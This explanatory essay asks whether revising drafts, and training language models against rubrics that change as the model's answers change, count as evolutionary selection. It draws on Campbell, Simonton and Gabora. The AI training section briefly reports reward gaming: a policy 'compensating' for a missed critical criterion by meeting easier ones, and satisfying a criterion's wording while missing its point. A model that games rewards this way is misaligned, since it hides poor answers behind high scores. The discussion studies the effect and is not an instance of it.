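# Changing the selection criteria at every step: can creative thought and AI self-critique be analysed as selection?

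## Selection, generations and model-written rubrics

Evolutionary search makes many candidate solutions to a problem, grades them all by one standard, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats. In creative work, the standard often seems to change along the way. A writer who finishes a draft may have a new idea of what the piece should be, and will judge the next draft by that. In some methods now used to train language models, the model's answers similarly prompt changes to the rubric, the written list of criteria used to score later answers. Researchers in several fields disagree about whether such a process is still selection.

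In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user with diabetes who asks how to store insulin. The initial rubric gives an answer 10 points for explaining that unopened insulin belongs in a refrigerator and that opened insulin generally keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature, depending on the formulation. It gives 7 points for warning against sunlight and heat, and deducts 10 for falsely claiming that insulin can be frozen or kept above 30°C. The model in training writes several answers. One notes that degludec, a long-acting insulin, keeps for up to 56 days, and that cloudy insulins need rolling rather than shaking. Another gives separate advice for insulin pens. The same model then reads the answers alongside the rubric and writes criteria for what the rubric missed: 7 points for storage times for specific types of insulin, 6 for the advice on rolling, 6 for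 storage rules specific to pens, and 5 for referring the user to the package insert, a pharmacist or a doctor.

The added criteria can decide which answers score higher. Two answers that both meet the two positive criteria in the original rubric and avoid the error each score 17 out of 17, so training favours neither. The new criteria are worth 24 points together. An answer with the type-specific durations and the advice on rolling gets 13 of them (0.54), while an answer that covers only pens gets 6 (0.25). Training then makes answers like the first more likely. When the question comes up again, the model has changed, and its rubric contains criteria derived from its own earlier answers.

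An evolving rubric is one that changes during training in response to the model's answers. Part of the insulin case looks like ordinary selection, in that some answers did better than others because of what they contained, and the model learned to produce more answers like them. The difficulty is that earlier answers influenced the rubric used to judge later ones.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

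*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, quotes the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential fitness). The conditions do not mention genes or require new variants to arise at random, which is one reason people have tried to apply them to ideas and texts.

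"Selection" can mean this whole cycle or only one part of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Peter Gildenhuys calls the wide sense "capacious" and the narrow one "focused". In the focused sense, selection changes the makeup of a set of candidates because some process keeps or copies certain candidates more than others on account of their traits. It requires existing variation, and inheritance is separate from it. Change by chance, which biologists call drift, does not count as selection. If a fire destroys half the manuscripts in a library, the collection changes, but the fire has selected the survivors only if something about them helped them survive.

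Godfrey-Smith's chapter also gives the simplest mathematical model of the process, known as the replicator dynamics. A large population contains two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly and all at once, and the parents then die. Let *p* be the share of A in the population, and let *a* and *b* be the average numbers of offspring that A and B leave. A's share in the next generation is

*p′* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

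If A's share starts at 0.5 and each A leaves three offspring while each B leaves one, A's share rises to 0.75 after one generation and 0.9 after two. That forecast holds only if *a* and *b* stay constant. If the advantage reverses after the first generation, so that each B leaves three offspring and each A leaves one, A's share returns to 0.5 in the second, even though selection occurred in both generations.

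### The generational algorithm and its assumptions

Evolutionary algorithms turn the biological process into a procedure for solving problems. Their general scheme, as the textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* presents it, comes down to four steps:

1. Make a set of candidates, usually at random.
2. Score every candidate with the same fitness function.
3. Copy the better candidates, with changes.
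4. Replace the old set with the new one, and go back to step 2.

A generation is a set of candidates that the procedure compares with one another before replacing any of them. The fitness function is the standard for that comparison, written as a formula or program. In the chapter's words, it "defines what improvement means".

The chapter illustrates this with a search for the whole number that has the largest square. The algorithm stores each number as a string of binary digits, so 18 becomes 10010, and its fitness is 18 squared, or 324. A copy with one digit flipped might be 11010, which is 26 and scores 676, or 00010, which is 2 and scores 4. The next round will probably keep the 26 and drop the 2. The population improves as a result, although no individual number changes.

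Four assumptions come with the procedure:

- Rivals share a standard.
- The standard stays put between generations.
- The candidates do not set the standard.
- Scores from different times can be compared.

The four conditions obviously hold when numbers are selected by their squares. The same formula applies to 18 and 26, it is the same in the first generation and the hundredth, no number can change it, and 676 ranks above 324 no matter when the computer calculates them. Each condition can fail when the candidates are essays, theories or medical advice.

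Some philosophers of biology build the shared standard into the definition of selection. In the 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Selection*, Robert Brandon defines it as differential reproduction due to differential fitness "within a common selective environment". In his example, two genotypes of a plant grow equally well under equal conditions, but by chance more seeds of one genotype fall on soil contaminated with lead, and that genotype leaves fewer descendants. Brandon denies that this is selection, because the cause lies in the soil and not in the plants. He counts an environment as common if the competing types keep the same order of fitness across the places where they grow, even though conditions vary from plant to plant, as they always do in nature.

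Marking can go wrong in the same way. If a teacher marks one essay for brevity and the next for detail, the difference in marks may come only from the change in criteria. The problem is most serious in a revision chain, where each new draft responds to a critique of the last. There may be only one draft at a time, and each may be judged by criteria applied to no other draft.

The assumption that the standard stays fixed is separate from the assumption that the candidates do not set it. A climate can turn colder for reasons unrelated to the animals living in it, which violates only the first assumption. In the insulin case, the standard changed because of what the candidates contained. If no answer had mentioned pens, the model might never have written a criterion about them.

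Once the rubric has changed, comparing scores over time can be misleading. The average score can rise because the answers have improved or because the rubric has become easier, and it can stay flat even as the answers improve if the rubric is getting harder.

### Training a model on rubric scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It produces each possible answer with some probability. Training assigns a number, the reward, to sampled answers and adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more probable. For mathematics or code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the result. Questions such as how to store insulin have many acceptable answers and no such check, so training can use a rubric to score the answers instead.

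Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a version in which the rubric never changes. Before training, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. During training, the policy writes 16 answers to the question, and another model, the grader, checks each answer against the criteria. The policy then shifts towards the answers that scored well relative to the rest of the group, and the cycle starts again.

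To turn the grader's verdicts into one number, Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted sum:

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *r* is the reward, *k* is the number of criteria, each *c* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and each *w* is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps long rubrics from giving larger rewards than short ones. The weights in their experiments are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

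A rubric with two essential criteria and one of each other kind has a total weight of 3.9. An answer that misses one essential point but does everything else earns 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. An answer that makes both essential points but falls into the pitfall and omits the rest earns 2/3.9, or 0.51. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property compensation, meaning that a policy can make up for a missed critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

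Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking it for a single mark from 1 to 10. This gave their best results overall, but made it somewhat harder to see where a mark came from. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default in November 2026 was still to add or average the criterion scores, with weights where the task supplies them. Commercial developers use rubrics too. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the reports often document them only in part.

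This training closely resembles the generational algorithm. The 16 answers are the candidates, and the rubric and grader together serve as the fitness function. The resemblance is weakest for inheritance, because training changes the policy instead of copying answers into the next round. The changed policy then produces new answers that tend to resemble the ones that scored well.

### Text, grader and writer

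The phrase "the rubric evolves" is ambiguous, because the wording of the criteria, the grader that applies them and the model that writes them can each change independently.

Changes to the rubric's text are the easiest to see. During training, *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model for research questions, began to put unwanted Python code in its answers. The initial rubric had no criterion about code. A rubric generator, a model that writes criteria, compared the current answers and added a penalty for code, which then became less common. A criterion can also stop distinguishing between answers. Once every answer mentions refrigeration, they all get the points for it. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) calls this saturation.

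The system in *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with checks on whatever differences remain, and rescores the same answers before it updates the policy. It keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points for each one constant, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. Replacing criteria still changes the standard, so the same answer may score 0.8 before a replacement and 0.6 after it.

The judge that applies a rubric can change while the rubric's wording stays the same. Rubric-ARM, a method that *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses for comparison, alternates between updating the rubric generator and updating the judge, using labels that record which of two answers is preferable. A criterion such as "mathematical accuracy" may therefore reward different answers after the judge is updated.

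Shan and Shao call this semantic drift, and propose to measure it by grading one frozen set of answers at the start of training and again later. The drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it is zero when the correlation is perfect. They had not yet tested the measure. They also count as drift two changes in the candidates (the policy's answers) that can happen while the standard stays the same: the answers improve, so that a criterion applies to different material, or the policy learns to satisfy a criterion's wording while missing the point. With a frozen grader and an unchanged rubric, their measure would detect neither change, since the frozen answers would get much the same scores as before.

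The model that writes the criteria may be an outside model that training does not change. Guan and colleagues report that DR Tulu's training used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write its evolving criteria. In their own system, one model is both the policy and the rubric generator. Because the two roles share parameters, an update that improves the model's answers can also change the criteria it writes next, even if training rewards only the answers. One model can also write the criteria while another applies them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compares arrangements in which the policy does both jobs, an outside model does both, or the outside model writes the criteria and the policy applies them.

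Most of these systems keep part of the grading fixed. Guan and colleagues never alter the original criteria for a question, they use a frozen copy of the untrained policy to screen new criteria for errors, and their grader is a separate frozen model. Any part of the grading that the trained model cannot change is an outside anchor. The trained model therefore seldom sets the whole standard itself, and how much it sets varies a good deal between systems.

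### Four views

The disagreement over whether such processes are selection began long before language models. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, which means trying ideas whose worth is not known in advance and keeping those that work. On this view, a thinker can select while considering one idea at a time. Liane Gabora, also a psychologist, objects that each idea changes the criteria for judging the next, so creative thought is better described as honing, the reworking of one vague idea in changing contexts. Some biologists offer a third view, pointing out that organisms alter their own surroundings and therefore the traits that selection favours, yet selection continues. Some researchers in evolutionary computing have stopped using a fixed fitness function but still regard their method as evolutionary search.

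## The case that creative thought is selection, one candidate at a time

A thief who has stolen a bank card but does not know the PIN can type 0000, then 0001, and so on up to 9999. The thief tries one number at a time, and a failure gives no clue about what to try next. The thief still ends up keeping one number out of 10,000 because it has a property the others lack. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Gary Cziko (1995) gives this as an example of a problem that only blind guesses and selection by hindsight can solve. The guesses are "blind" in Donald Campbell's sense because the thief cannot tell beforehand which one will work, even though they follow numerical order and so are not random.

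In a passage that Cziko quotes, Campbell called blind variation and selective retention (BVSR) fundamental "to all genuine increases in knowledge". But people often reach good ideas without trying anything out. Campbell replied that they use shortcuts. An animal that can see a wall does not have to walk into it, and a person who remembers the wall can plan a route around it at home. Sight and memory stand in for the collision, and Campbell called such stand-ins vicarious selectors. He held that they arose through earlier trial and error and still work by it, as when someone runs through several routes in imagination. On this account, a novelist who strikes out a sentence before anyone reads it is using a stand-in for the reader.

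Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, gave a very general argument for this view. Suppose a process regularly meets some requirement that nothing forces it to meet. Luck could explain one success but is unlikely to explain a long run of them. Something may have guided the process, but then the guidance needs explaining too, and it came about either by luck or by earlier selection. One of their examples is gravel on a road, which passing tyres scatter with no bias towards the edge. Stones that land in the path of the traffic are moved again, while those that land at the edge stay there, so gravel collects along the edges without anyone having to compare one stone with another.

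The argument makes it plausible that selection lies somewhere in the history of every skill, but it does not follow that each use of the skill is selection. Cziko concedes this with the example of a locksmith who pushes a blank key into a lock, looks at the marks the lock has left, and files the key accordingly. The key comes to fit although the locksmith has rejected no other keys. Cziko calls this process "instruction", and thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism that produces fit works by selection while it is running.

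### Campbell's three essentials

In a 1969 article on social and cultural evolution, Campbell listed "three essentials" for the evolution of new adaptive forms. As Psych Web's *Creativity* quotes them, they come to this:

1. Variations occur, such as mutations in organisms or exploratory responses in learning.
2. There are "consistent selective criteria", by which some kinds of variation survive or spread and others do not.
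3. Some mechanism preserves or copies the successful variations, as chromosomes do in organisms and memory does in learning.

Because Campbell's criteria must be "consistent", changing them is a problem on his own terms. On the gravel road, for example, if a crew moved the lanes every night so that traffic ran along the previous day's edge, the tyres would scatter the gravel that had collected there. Stones would still tend to leave the path of the traffic on any one day, but gravel would never build up anywhere.

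Campbell later returned to the point, considering changes that the variations themselves cause. In *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* (1975), he granted that every mutation alters its own conditions of selection to some degree, but added that "this change must be trivial for natural selection to work". *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, applies the same condition to societies. There are few major nations, and each makes up so much of the others' environment that a change in one may alter what all of them have to adapt to. Campbell feared this would lead to runaway positive feedback, with nothing to correct mistakes. He thought natural selection was much more likely to shape how neighbourhood laundries are organised than how nations are.

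Campbell did not apply this warning to creative thought, but if his theory covers thought as well as societies, the same condition ought to hold for both. A poet who tries forty adjectives for one line is much like the laundries, since no single adjective does much to change which word would suit the line. But a novelist who makes a minor character the narrator in the second draft changes what every later chapter must do. That draft is a large part of the next one's environment, as a major nation is of its neighbours'. Whether Campbell's condition holds therefore depends on how much each candidate changes the standard, and it may hold at one stage of a book but not at another.

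### Candidates that arrive in sequence

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been the theory's main defender since the 1980s. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), he distinguishes cases by when and where the candidates are tested.

Candidates can face selection simultaneously, as rival organisms do, or sequentially. Simonton's model for sequential selection is operant conditioning, the type of learning that the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied. A rat in a cage sniffs, scratches and eventually presses a lever, which releases food. The rat does one thing at a time, but over the next hour it presses the lever more often and scratches less. Its mix of responses has changed because of what each response led to, which is close to the ordinary meaning of selection.

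A test can also be external, as when an inventor switches on a lamp, or internal, as when the inventor pictures the lamp and notices a fault. Simonton sees a problem only with selection that is both simultaneous and internal, because working memory would have to hold and assess at least two ideas at once. Visual artists can perhaps do this with simple images. In most creative thinking the candidates come one at a time, so the theory depends heavily on whether sequential selection is really selection.

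Operant conditioning suggests that selection can work on one candidate at a time, and even that the criteria can change along the way. In shaping, a trainer who wants a pigeon to turn in a full circle first rewards any movement to the left, then only a quarter turn, and later only a half turn. The trainer raises the requirement as the pigeon progresses. But the trainer knows from the start what the pigeon should end up doing, and someone writing a novel often has no such goal.

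Unlike the rat, people can also go back to candidates they have set aside. Simonton calls this backtracking: a creator tries several ideas, hopes for something better, and then finds that an earlier one was the best. Simonton (2013) describes the last stage of creativity as an "informed" choice of the best option among those generated. For example, a painter may make ten sketches over a month, with a different idea of the picture each week, and then compare all ten and choose one. The painter applies one standard to every sketch in that comparison, so for that choice the ten form a generation, even though the painter made them one by one. This works only for sketches the painter has kept, because one thrown away in the first week was judged only by that week's standard.

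### Final utility

To define how creative an idea is, Simonton gives it three measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- *p* is the probability that the idea comes up at the outset. It is 1 for an idea that comes instantly and 0 for one that needs a period of incubation.
- *u* is the idea's final utility, for instance the share of the usefulness criteria that it meets.
- *v* is the creator's prior knowledge of that utility, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise.

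An idea is original to the extent that *p* is low, and surprising to the extent that *v* is low. Its creativity, *c*, is originality times utility times surprise:

*c* = (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*)

Suppose an inventor has ten requirements for a lamp filament. An unusual material comes to mind only after some effort (*p* = 0.1). The inventor has a hunch about how well it will do (*v* = 0.5), and it meets nine of the requirements (*u* = 0.9). The idea's creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Without the hunch, *v* would be 0 and creativity would rise to 0.81. If the inventor had known exactly how the material would perform, *v* would be 1 and creativity would fall to 0, however rare and useful the idea was.

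Simonton defines a blind idea as one for which *v* is close to 0. The formula implies that a highly creative idea must be largely blind, and a creator who does not know how useful an idea is has to test it to find out. Simonton thus derives BVSR from a definition of creativity, and he admits that a critic can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the definition.

The measure most relevant to changing criteria is utility, *u*. Simonton sets its value at the time the creative product is fixed, so ideas from the first day and the last day are both judged in hindsight against the same finished work, however often the creator's aims changed in between.

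The creator could not have judged the ideas by their final utility at the time. A playwright might have two ideas for the opening scene of a comedy, with scene A worth 0.8 and scene B worth 0.4 by the standards of comedy. By the last draft the play has become a tragedy, for which A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.9. If the playwright threw B away in the first week, they did select between the scenes, but by a standard that ranked them in the opposite order from their final utility. The playwright can still retrieve B if they left it in a drawer. The final utilities are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain which scene the playwright kept.

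The formula would need a separate utility for each stage of the work in order to describe the choice itself. Simonton mentions that earlier versions put subscripts on some of the measures to mark the order of trials. He left them out in 2022 because his demonstrations did not need them, but an account of changing criteria probably does.

Final utility is also biased towards the ideas that survive. A playwright writes later scenes to fit the earlier ones they kept, so an opening scene may suit the finished play very well simply because the rest was written to go with it. If the playwright had kept a different opening, the play might have turned out differently, and so might the standard for judging both openings.

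The inventor knows that a filament must last, but not whether this one will. A test settles the question, and the result still counts a month later. Similarly, when James Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so Simonton's *v* was about 0.25 for each. The playwright does not yet know what the scene has to achieve. Here *v* is low too, because nobody can know how well an idea will meet criteria that do not exist yet. The formula therefore treats changing criteria as another source of blindness, and gives a higher creativity score to ideas that happen to suit the final version. But only the inventor and Watson had the consistent criteria that Campbell required.

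### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

Simonton's best-known test case is *Guernica*, which Pablo Picasso painted in 1937 after the bombing of the Basque town of that name. It is a good subject because Picasso left many preparatory sketches. Gabora (2013) counts 45, all numbered and dated, so they can be put in order.

If variation is blind, creators cannot tell in advance what will work, so later attempts in such a series should be no better on average than earlier ones, and the correlation between order and utility should be close to zero. A creator with foresight would improve fairly steadily. In a 2007 study, Simonton used ratings of Picasso's sketches for the components of the mural and found that progress was not monotonic, meaning that it went backwards as well as forwards. He also sees many more variations in the series than the mural needed, along with clear cases of backtracking.

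Gabora (2007), in *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian*, argued that uneven progress does not justify calling the process Darwinian, and raised concerns about the study's method. The first criticism is strong, because someone who reworks a single vague idea can also take wrong turns and come back. Picasso's uneven progress therefore does not show that he was choosing among rival ideas, though it does count against the view that he worked straight towards a goal he could see from the start.

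Changing criteria could produce the same pattern. Suppose each sketch improved on the last by the standard Picasso held that day, but the standard changed with every sketch, as Gabora believes it did. Measured against the finished mural, the series would still go up and down. Picasso had begun with a different subject, an artist's studio, and a sketch that suited that picture could easily look like a detour on the way to *Guernica*. It is therefore impossible to determine from ratings of the sketches whether he searched blindly for a fixed goal or made steady progress towards a series of different goals.

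Simonton writes that a single case study like this one can illustrate the theory but cannot confirm it outright, and he would like to see a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, he would regard the theory as false for exceptional creativity. Such a sample could show how common false starts are. To find out whether the criteria stayed the same, researchers would also need a record of what the creators were aiming at in each attempt.

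### Variation with some foresight

Most creators have some idea of what will work, and Simonton allows for this by making blindness a matter of degree. He defines how "sighted" an idea is as *p* × *u* × *v*. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 for creativity and 0.25 for sightedness, so it is partly guided and partly blind. He thinks much everyday creativity is at about this modest level.

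In 2015 Arne Dietrich and Hilde Haider proposed a variant that gives foresight a larger role. A thinker predicts how an idea is likely to fare, and the prediction partly determines which ideas the thinker produces. A songwriter who expects a tune to be too high for the singer may change it before humming a note. The variation is then no longer independent of the test, but the prediction can be wrong, so the idea still needs to be tested.

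This is closer than the thief at the cash machine to how people seem to work, but the better the predictions are, the less is left for selection to explain. The variant also relies on fairly stable criteria, because predicting a test is of little use if the test changes before the idea is ready.

### Refinement and the limits of blind variation

In 1999 Simonton called the theory Darwinian, but by 2022 he considered that a mistake. Campbell's 1960 article does not cite Darwin, and the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain published a similar account of invention in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. If the theory is not called Darwinian, its defenders no longer have to answer the objections that ideas have no genes and that people do not produce them at random. But the theory is more closely tied to Darwin than Simonton suggests, since Campbell described his own view of biological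 and social evolution as neo-Darwinian. With or without the comparison to Darwin, the theory still requires consistent selection criteria, because Campbell himself considered them essential.

Simonton's other concession concerns iterative algorithms, which improve a rough answer step by step. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can start with 1, divide 2 by it, and average the two numbers to get 1.5. Doing the same with 1.5 gives about 1.4167, and the next step gives 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Simonton accepts that such steps are not independent blind variations, because each one is calculated to reduce the error in the last. Blind variation should not produce this steady improvement.

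Simonton makes this concession for algorithms and does not extend it to all refinement, but it is clearly relevant to revision chains. Suppose a writer learns from a critique that the second paragraph of an essay repeats the first, and cuts it. The writer is responding to a known fault, much as the locksmith files the key where the lock has marked it. The writer did not choose between rival drafts, and had good reason to expect the change to help. To the extent that a revision chain works like this, it falls outside BVSR even if the criteria never change.

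A revision chain can still involve selection. The writer may think of several ways to fix a paragraph and reject all but one, or an editor may keep every draft and choose the third of seven. The drafts also become blinder if the critiques are unreliable, since the writer then has less reason to expect that a change will help. But a chain whose criteria keep changing is not much like the square-root procedure either, because that procedure approaches a fixed number, the square root of 2. If each critique brings new criteria, a writer can correct every fault in one draft and then have to meet different criteria in the next.

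## The case that changing criteria rule selection out

Many critics of Campbell's theory object that people do not produce ideas at random. Gabora (2005), in *Creative Thought as a nonDarwinian Evolutionary Process*, set that objection aside because a probabilistic model can describe a process well even if nothing in it is random. Her own objection is that thoughts come one after another, and each affects how the thinker judges the next.

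She repeated the argument in her 2007 commentary on Simonton's *Guernica* study and in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011). It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection acts among the members of a generation.
2. The members of a generation face the same criteria.
3. In creative thought, each idea can alter the criteria for judging the next.
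4. Successive ideas therefore do not form a generation, and the thinker does not select among them.

Gabora draws the first premise from the mathematics of population genetics, which predicts no change in a population that has only one member or whose members are all alike. A type can spread only by leaving more copies than some other type. The competing individuals need not start life at the same time. Many species have overlapping life cycles, and Gabora accepts that a biologist can treat the individuals alive at one time as a generation.

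To support the third premise, Gabora imagines someone who thinks "It is raining" and tries three ways to continue: a reminder to take an umbrella, a question about why earthworms come out in the rain, and the first line of a song. To compare the three fairly, the person would have to return to the original thought after trying each one. But after the umbrella, the closest they can get is the thought that it is raining plus the memory of having considered an umbrella. Their criterion has changed too, because they now want the best next thought given that the umbrella has already come up. Gabora concludes that only the umbrella was judged by the original criterion.

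This example mixes a change in what the person knows with a change in what the person wants. In 2011 Gabora wrote that each idea alters the context for the next, if only because "having tried one thing you know it is not right". The thief at the cash machine also tries 0001 after learning that 0000 has failed, but the correct PIN stays the same. Knowing about a failure affects which candidate comes next but does not change the test. The playwright whose comedy turns into a tragedy has changed the test. The argument depends on changes like the playwright's, and "It is raining" does not show how common they are.

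### Thirty ideas

Gabora later wrote a reply to Dietrich and Haider's theory of creativity with the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. In it, Gabora and Kauffman (2016), in *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, distinguish Darwinian selection from selection in the everyday sense, in which a person has three ideas and chooses the best. Their example of Darwinian selection has four steps:

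1. A thinker generates 30 candidate ideas, 10 each of types A, B and C.
2. The thinker tests how effective they are, and the results affect how many "offspring ideas", or refined versions, each one has.
3. In the next generation, type A has grown to 15 ideas and type B has shrunk to 5, while type C still has 10.
4. The cycle repeats until only variants of A are left.

In the first round, each A idea leaves 1.5 offspring on average, each B idea 0.5 and each C idea 1. If those rates hold, A's share rises from 33% to 50%, then to 64% and 75%. The rates will hold only if the tests stay the same. If the thinker decides after one round to favour a feature that only the B ideas have, B will start to spread instead.

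Gabora and Kauffman know of no data suggesting that creative thought works by such shifts in numbers. People lean towards whichever idea seems best, rather than towards idea A because 60% of their candidates are variants of A and 40% variants of B. Gabora and Kauffman therefore accept that selection may play a role in creativity, but only in the everyday sense.

Frequency is not the reason for success in the Darwinian case either, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. All three types start with 10 ideas, and A spreads because its ideas do better on the tests. The shares are the result of selection, much as the thinker's final choice is. Choosing the best of three ideas also fits the focused sense of "selection", since what the ideas are like determines which one is kept. The everyday case lacks the rest of the cycle, in which the winners have varied offspring that face the tests again.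 Gabora and Kauffman are right that anyone who wants to call thought Darwinian has to find that cycle in it, and that a single choice is not enough.

They also point out that an artist can revive an idea from any time in the past, even one that seemed dead. Darwinian selection works through generations and, in their view, cannot bring back the dead. Ideas do differ from most animals in this way, but some seeds can lie in the soil for decades and then compete with plants many generations younger. Biologists do not usually conclude that selection has stopped in a meadow with such seeds, although the seeds do make generations harder to define.

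### Biased variation and acquired traits

Gabora has two further arguments against a Darwinian account, and both would apply even if a creator's criteria never changed.

One argument concerns how ideas arise. Natural selection explains adaptation when new variants are no more likely to be helpful than chance would make them, but creative people use knowledge and intuition to produce a few ideas that are likely to work. Suppose the thinker in the example had started with 24 ideas of type A and 3 each of B and C, because experience suggested that A was promising. A would dominate before any test. Gabora and Kauffman say that the better a creator anticipates the tests, the less there is for selection to explain.

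The other argument is that ideas, unlike organisms, pass on the changes they acquire. If a cat bites off a rat's tail, the rat's young still have tails. According to Gabora, Darwin had to explain how species accumulate change even though each generation loses what its parents acquired. Ideas don't present this problem, because once someone has put a handle on a cup, later cups can have handles. People also tend to rework an idea they hear from a friend before passing it on. Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, traces the difference to what she calls a self-assembly code. An organism uses its genes to build its body and also copies them to its offspring, without the changes its body has undergone. A musical score also contains instructions, but not for making more scores.

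Gabora argues that acquired changes swamp the effects of selection because they build up much faster. Suppose a poet has ten drafts with an average quality of 5. Throwing out the worst five raises the average to 6, and revising the rest raises it to 9. Selection adds one point and revision adds three. If revision had added 30 points, selection's share of the gain would have been tiny, but the poet would still have selected among the drafts.

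These arguments limit how much selection can explain in creative work, probably severely for a skilled writer who revises heavily, but they do not rule selection out. Lewontin's three conditions do not require variation to be random or parents to have acquired their traits in any particular way. Simonton made a historical version of this reply, noting that Darwin proposed a mechanism by which organisms could inherit acquired characteristics. Gabora answered that this proposal was never part of the theory of natural selection and is incompatible with it.

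### Honing

Gabora's alternative is honing, in which a single vague idea becomes definite as the creator considers it in different contexts. *The Form of a Half-baked Creative Idea* (2019) compares this to shining a light on an object from several directions. The shadows may seem to come from different objects, just as a creator's successive attempts may look like rival ideas when they are all versions of one idea.

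In *Honing Theory*, Gabora (2016) describes honing as a process that begins when a gap or inconsistency causes uncertainty and arousal, a state she calls psychological entropy. This state drives the creator to reconsider the material in one context after another, and each attempt changes how they see it, until the arousal fades. In her 2011 definition, honing transforms both the creator's view of the task and their worldview, meaning their whole internal model of the world.

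One of Picasso's unused sketches for *Guernica* shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. The final version may be more like an earlier sketch without the ladder. Simonton treats such cases as backtracking. On Gabora's reading, drawing the ladder changed Picasso's idea of the mother and of the whole painting, and the final version came from that changed idea, so he didn't go back to an earlier one even if two of the drawings look alike. Both accounts fit the same series of sketches, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

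Some of that evidence concerns memory. Many memories share the same neurons, so a thought can activate several at once. *Creative Interference and States of Potentiality in Analogy Problem Solving* (2013) suggests that a half-baked idea may result when overlapping memories interfere with each other, and adds that it seems easier to hold one vague idea in mind than several clear ones. Campbell could reply that the competition happens below awareness. Gabora objects that the brain would then need a separate part for every possible next thought, which does not fit with memories sharing neurons.

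*How Creative Ideas Take Shape* (2015) also reports an experiment in which naive judges found that people's responses fitted honing theory significantly better than structure mapping. Structure mapping is a theory of analogy in which a thinker first finds a similar case in memory and then matches its parts to those of the new problem. The result supports the idea that unfinished thoughts blend several sources. But structure mapping is not BVSR, so the experiment did not test whether people select among ideas.

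Honing and selection can also occur together. In *Creativity: Linchpin in the Quest for a Viable Theory of Cultural Evolution* (2018), Gabora says that examining a vague idea from different angles may produce new candidate ideas or simply sharpen the original. When it produces candidates, the creator may have to choose between them.

Arousal raises a further difficulty for Gabora's argument. If creators stop when their uncertainty has faded, they can apply the same test to every version, even as their specific aims change. A defender of Campbell could call this feeling a vicarious selector. Gabora could fairly respond that what makes creators uneasy depends on what they currently want, so the feeling may be no more stable than their aims.

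### Potential states and non-classical probability

Gabora also makes a mathematical claim in her 2005 paper. Suppose someone asks you "Are you angry?" in a hostile voice, and you answer yes and believe it. Had they asked sympathetically, you might have answered no and believed that. Gabora argues that before the question you were neither angry nor not angry, but in a state of mind that could become either, depending on the context.

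Classical probability, which follows Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms, works well for ignorance about something already settled. A coin under a cup is already heads or tails, and a probability of one half describes an observer's ignorance of which. Gabora cites proofs that ignorance about a thing's context, and about how the two will interact, requires a non-Kolmogorovian model of the kind used in quantum physics. She classes selection theory as a classical model and concludes that it cannot describe a stream of thought.

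The anger example does not need a non-classical model. Suppose you would say yes 80% of the time to a hostile voice and 20% of the time to a sympathetic one, and each voice is equally likely. The overall probability of a yes is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This ordinary calculation does not assume that you were already angry. A non-classical model is useful when probabilities from different contexts cannot fit together in one ordinary model, and nothing in the example shows that they cannot. The case for non-classical models is stronger in the study of concepts. *Creative Interference and States of Potentiality in Analogy Problem Solving* reports that a model with potential states accurately predicts how the properties people associate with a concept shift between contexts.

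The argument from changing criteria depends little on this claim. None of its premises is about probability, and a programmer could easily simulate a process in which each idea changes the rule for judging the next, using only ordinary random numbers. Gabora's 2011 discussion of sequence doesn't use the mathematics. The claim matters more to honing, because it supports the view that the alternatives don't exist until the creator thinks of them. If so, nobody can select among them beforehand, but once Picasso has drawn two sketches, both exist.

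### The exchange over Picasso's sketches

In 2007 Simonton replied that a new sketch by Picasso did not necessarily replace the one before. It often added to the set of sketches that he could still use in the painting. Although Picasso made the sketches in sequence, they became simultaneous alternatives that he could select among.

Gabora answered that it does not matter whether Picasso saw the sketches as a pile. While drawing each sketch, he was also thinking about how its figures related to others and what the painting should achieve. By the time he started the next one, he had a different conception of the work, and he made and judged the new sketch in light of it.

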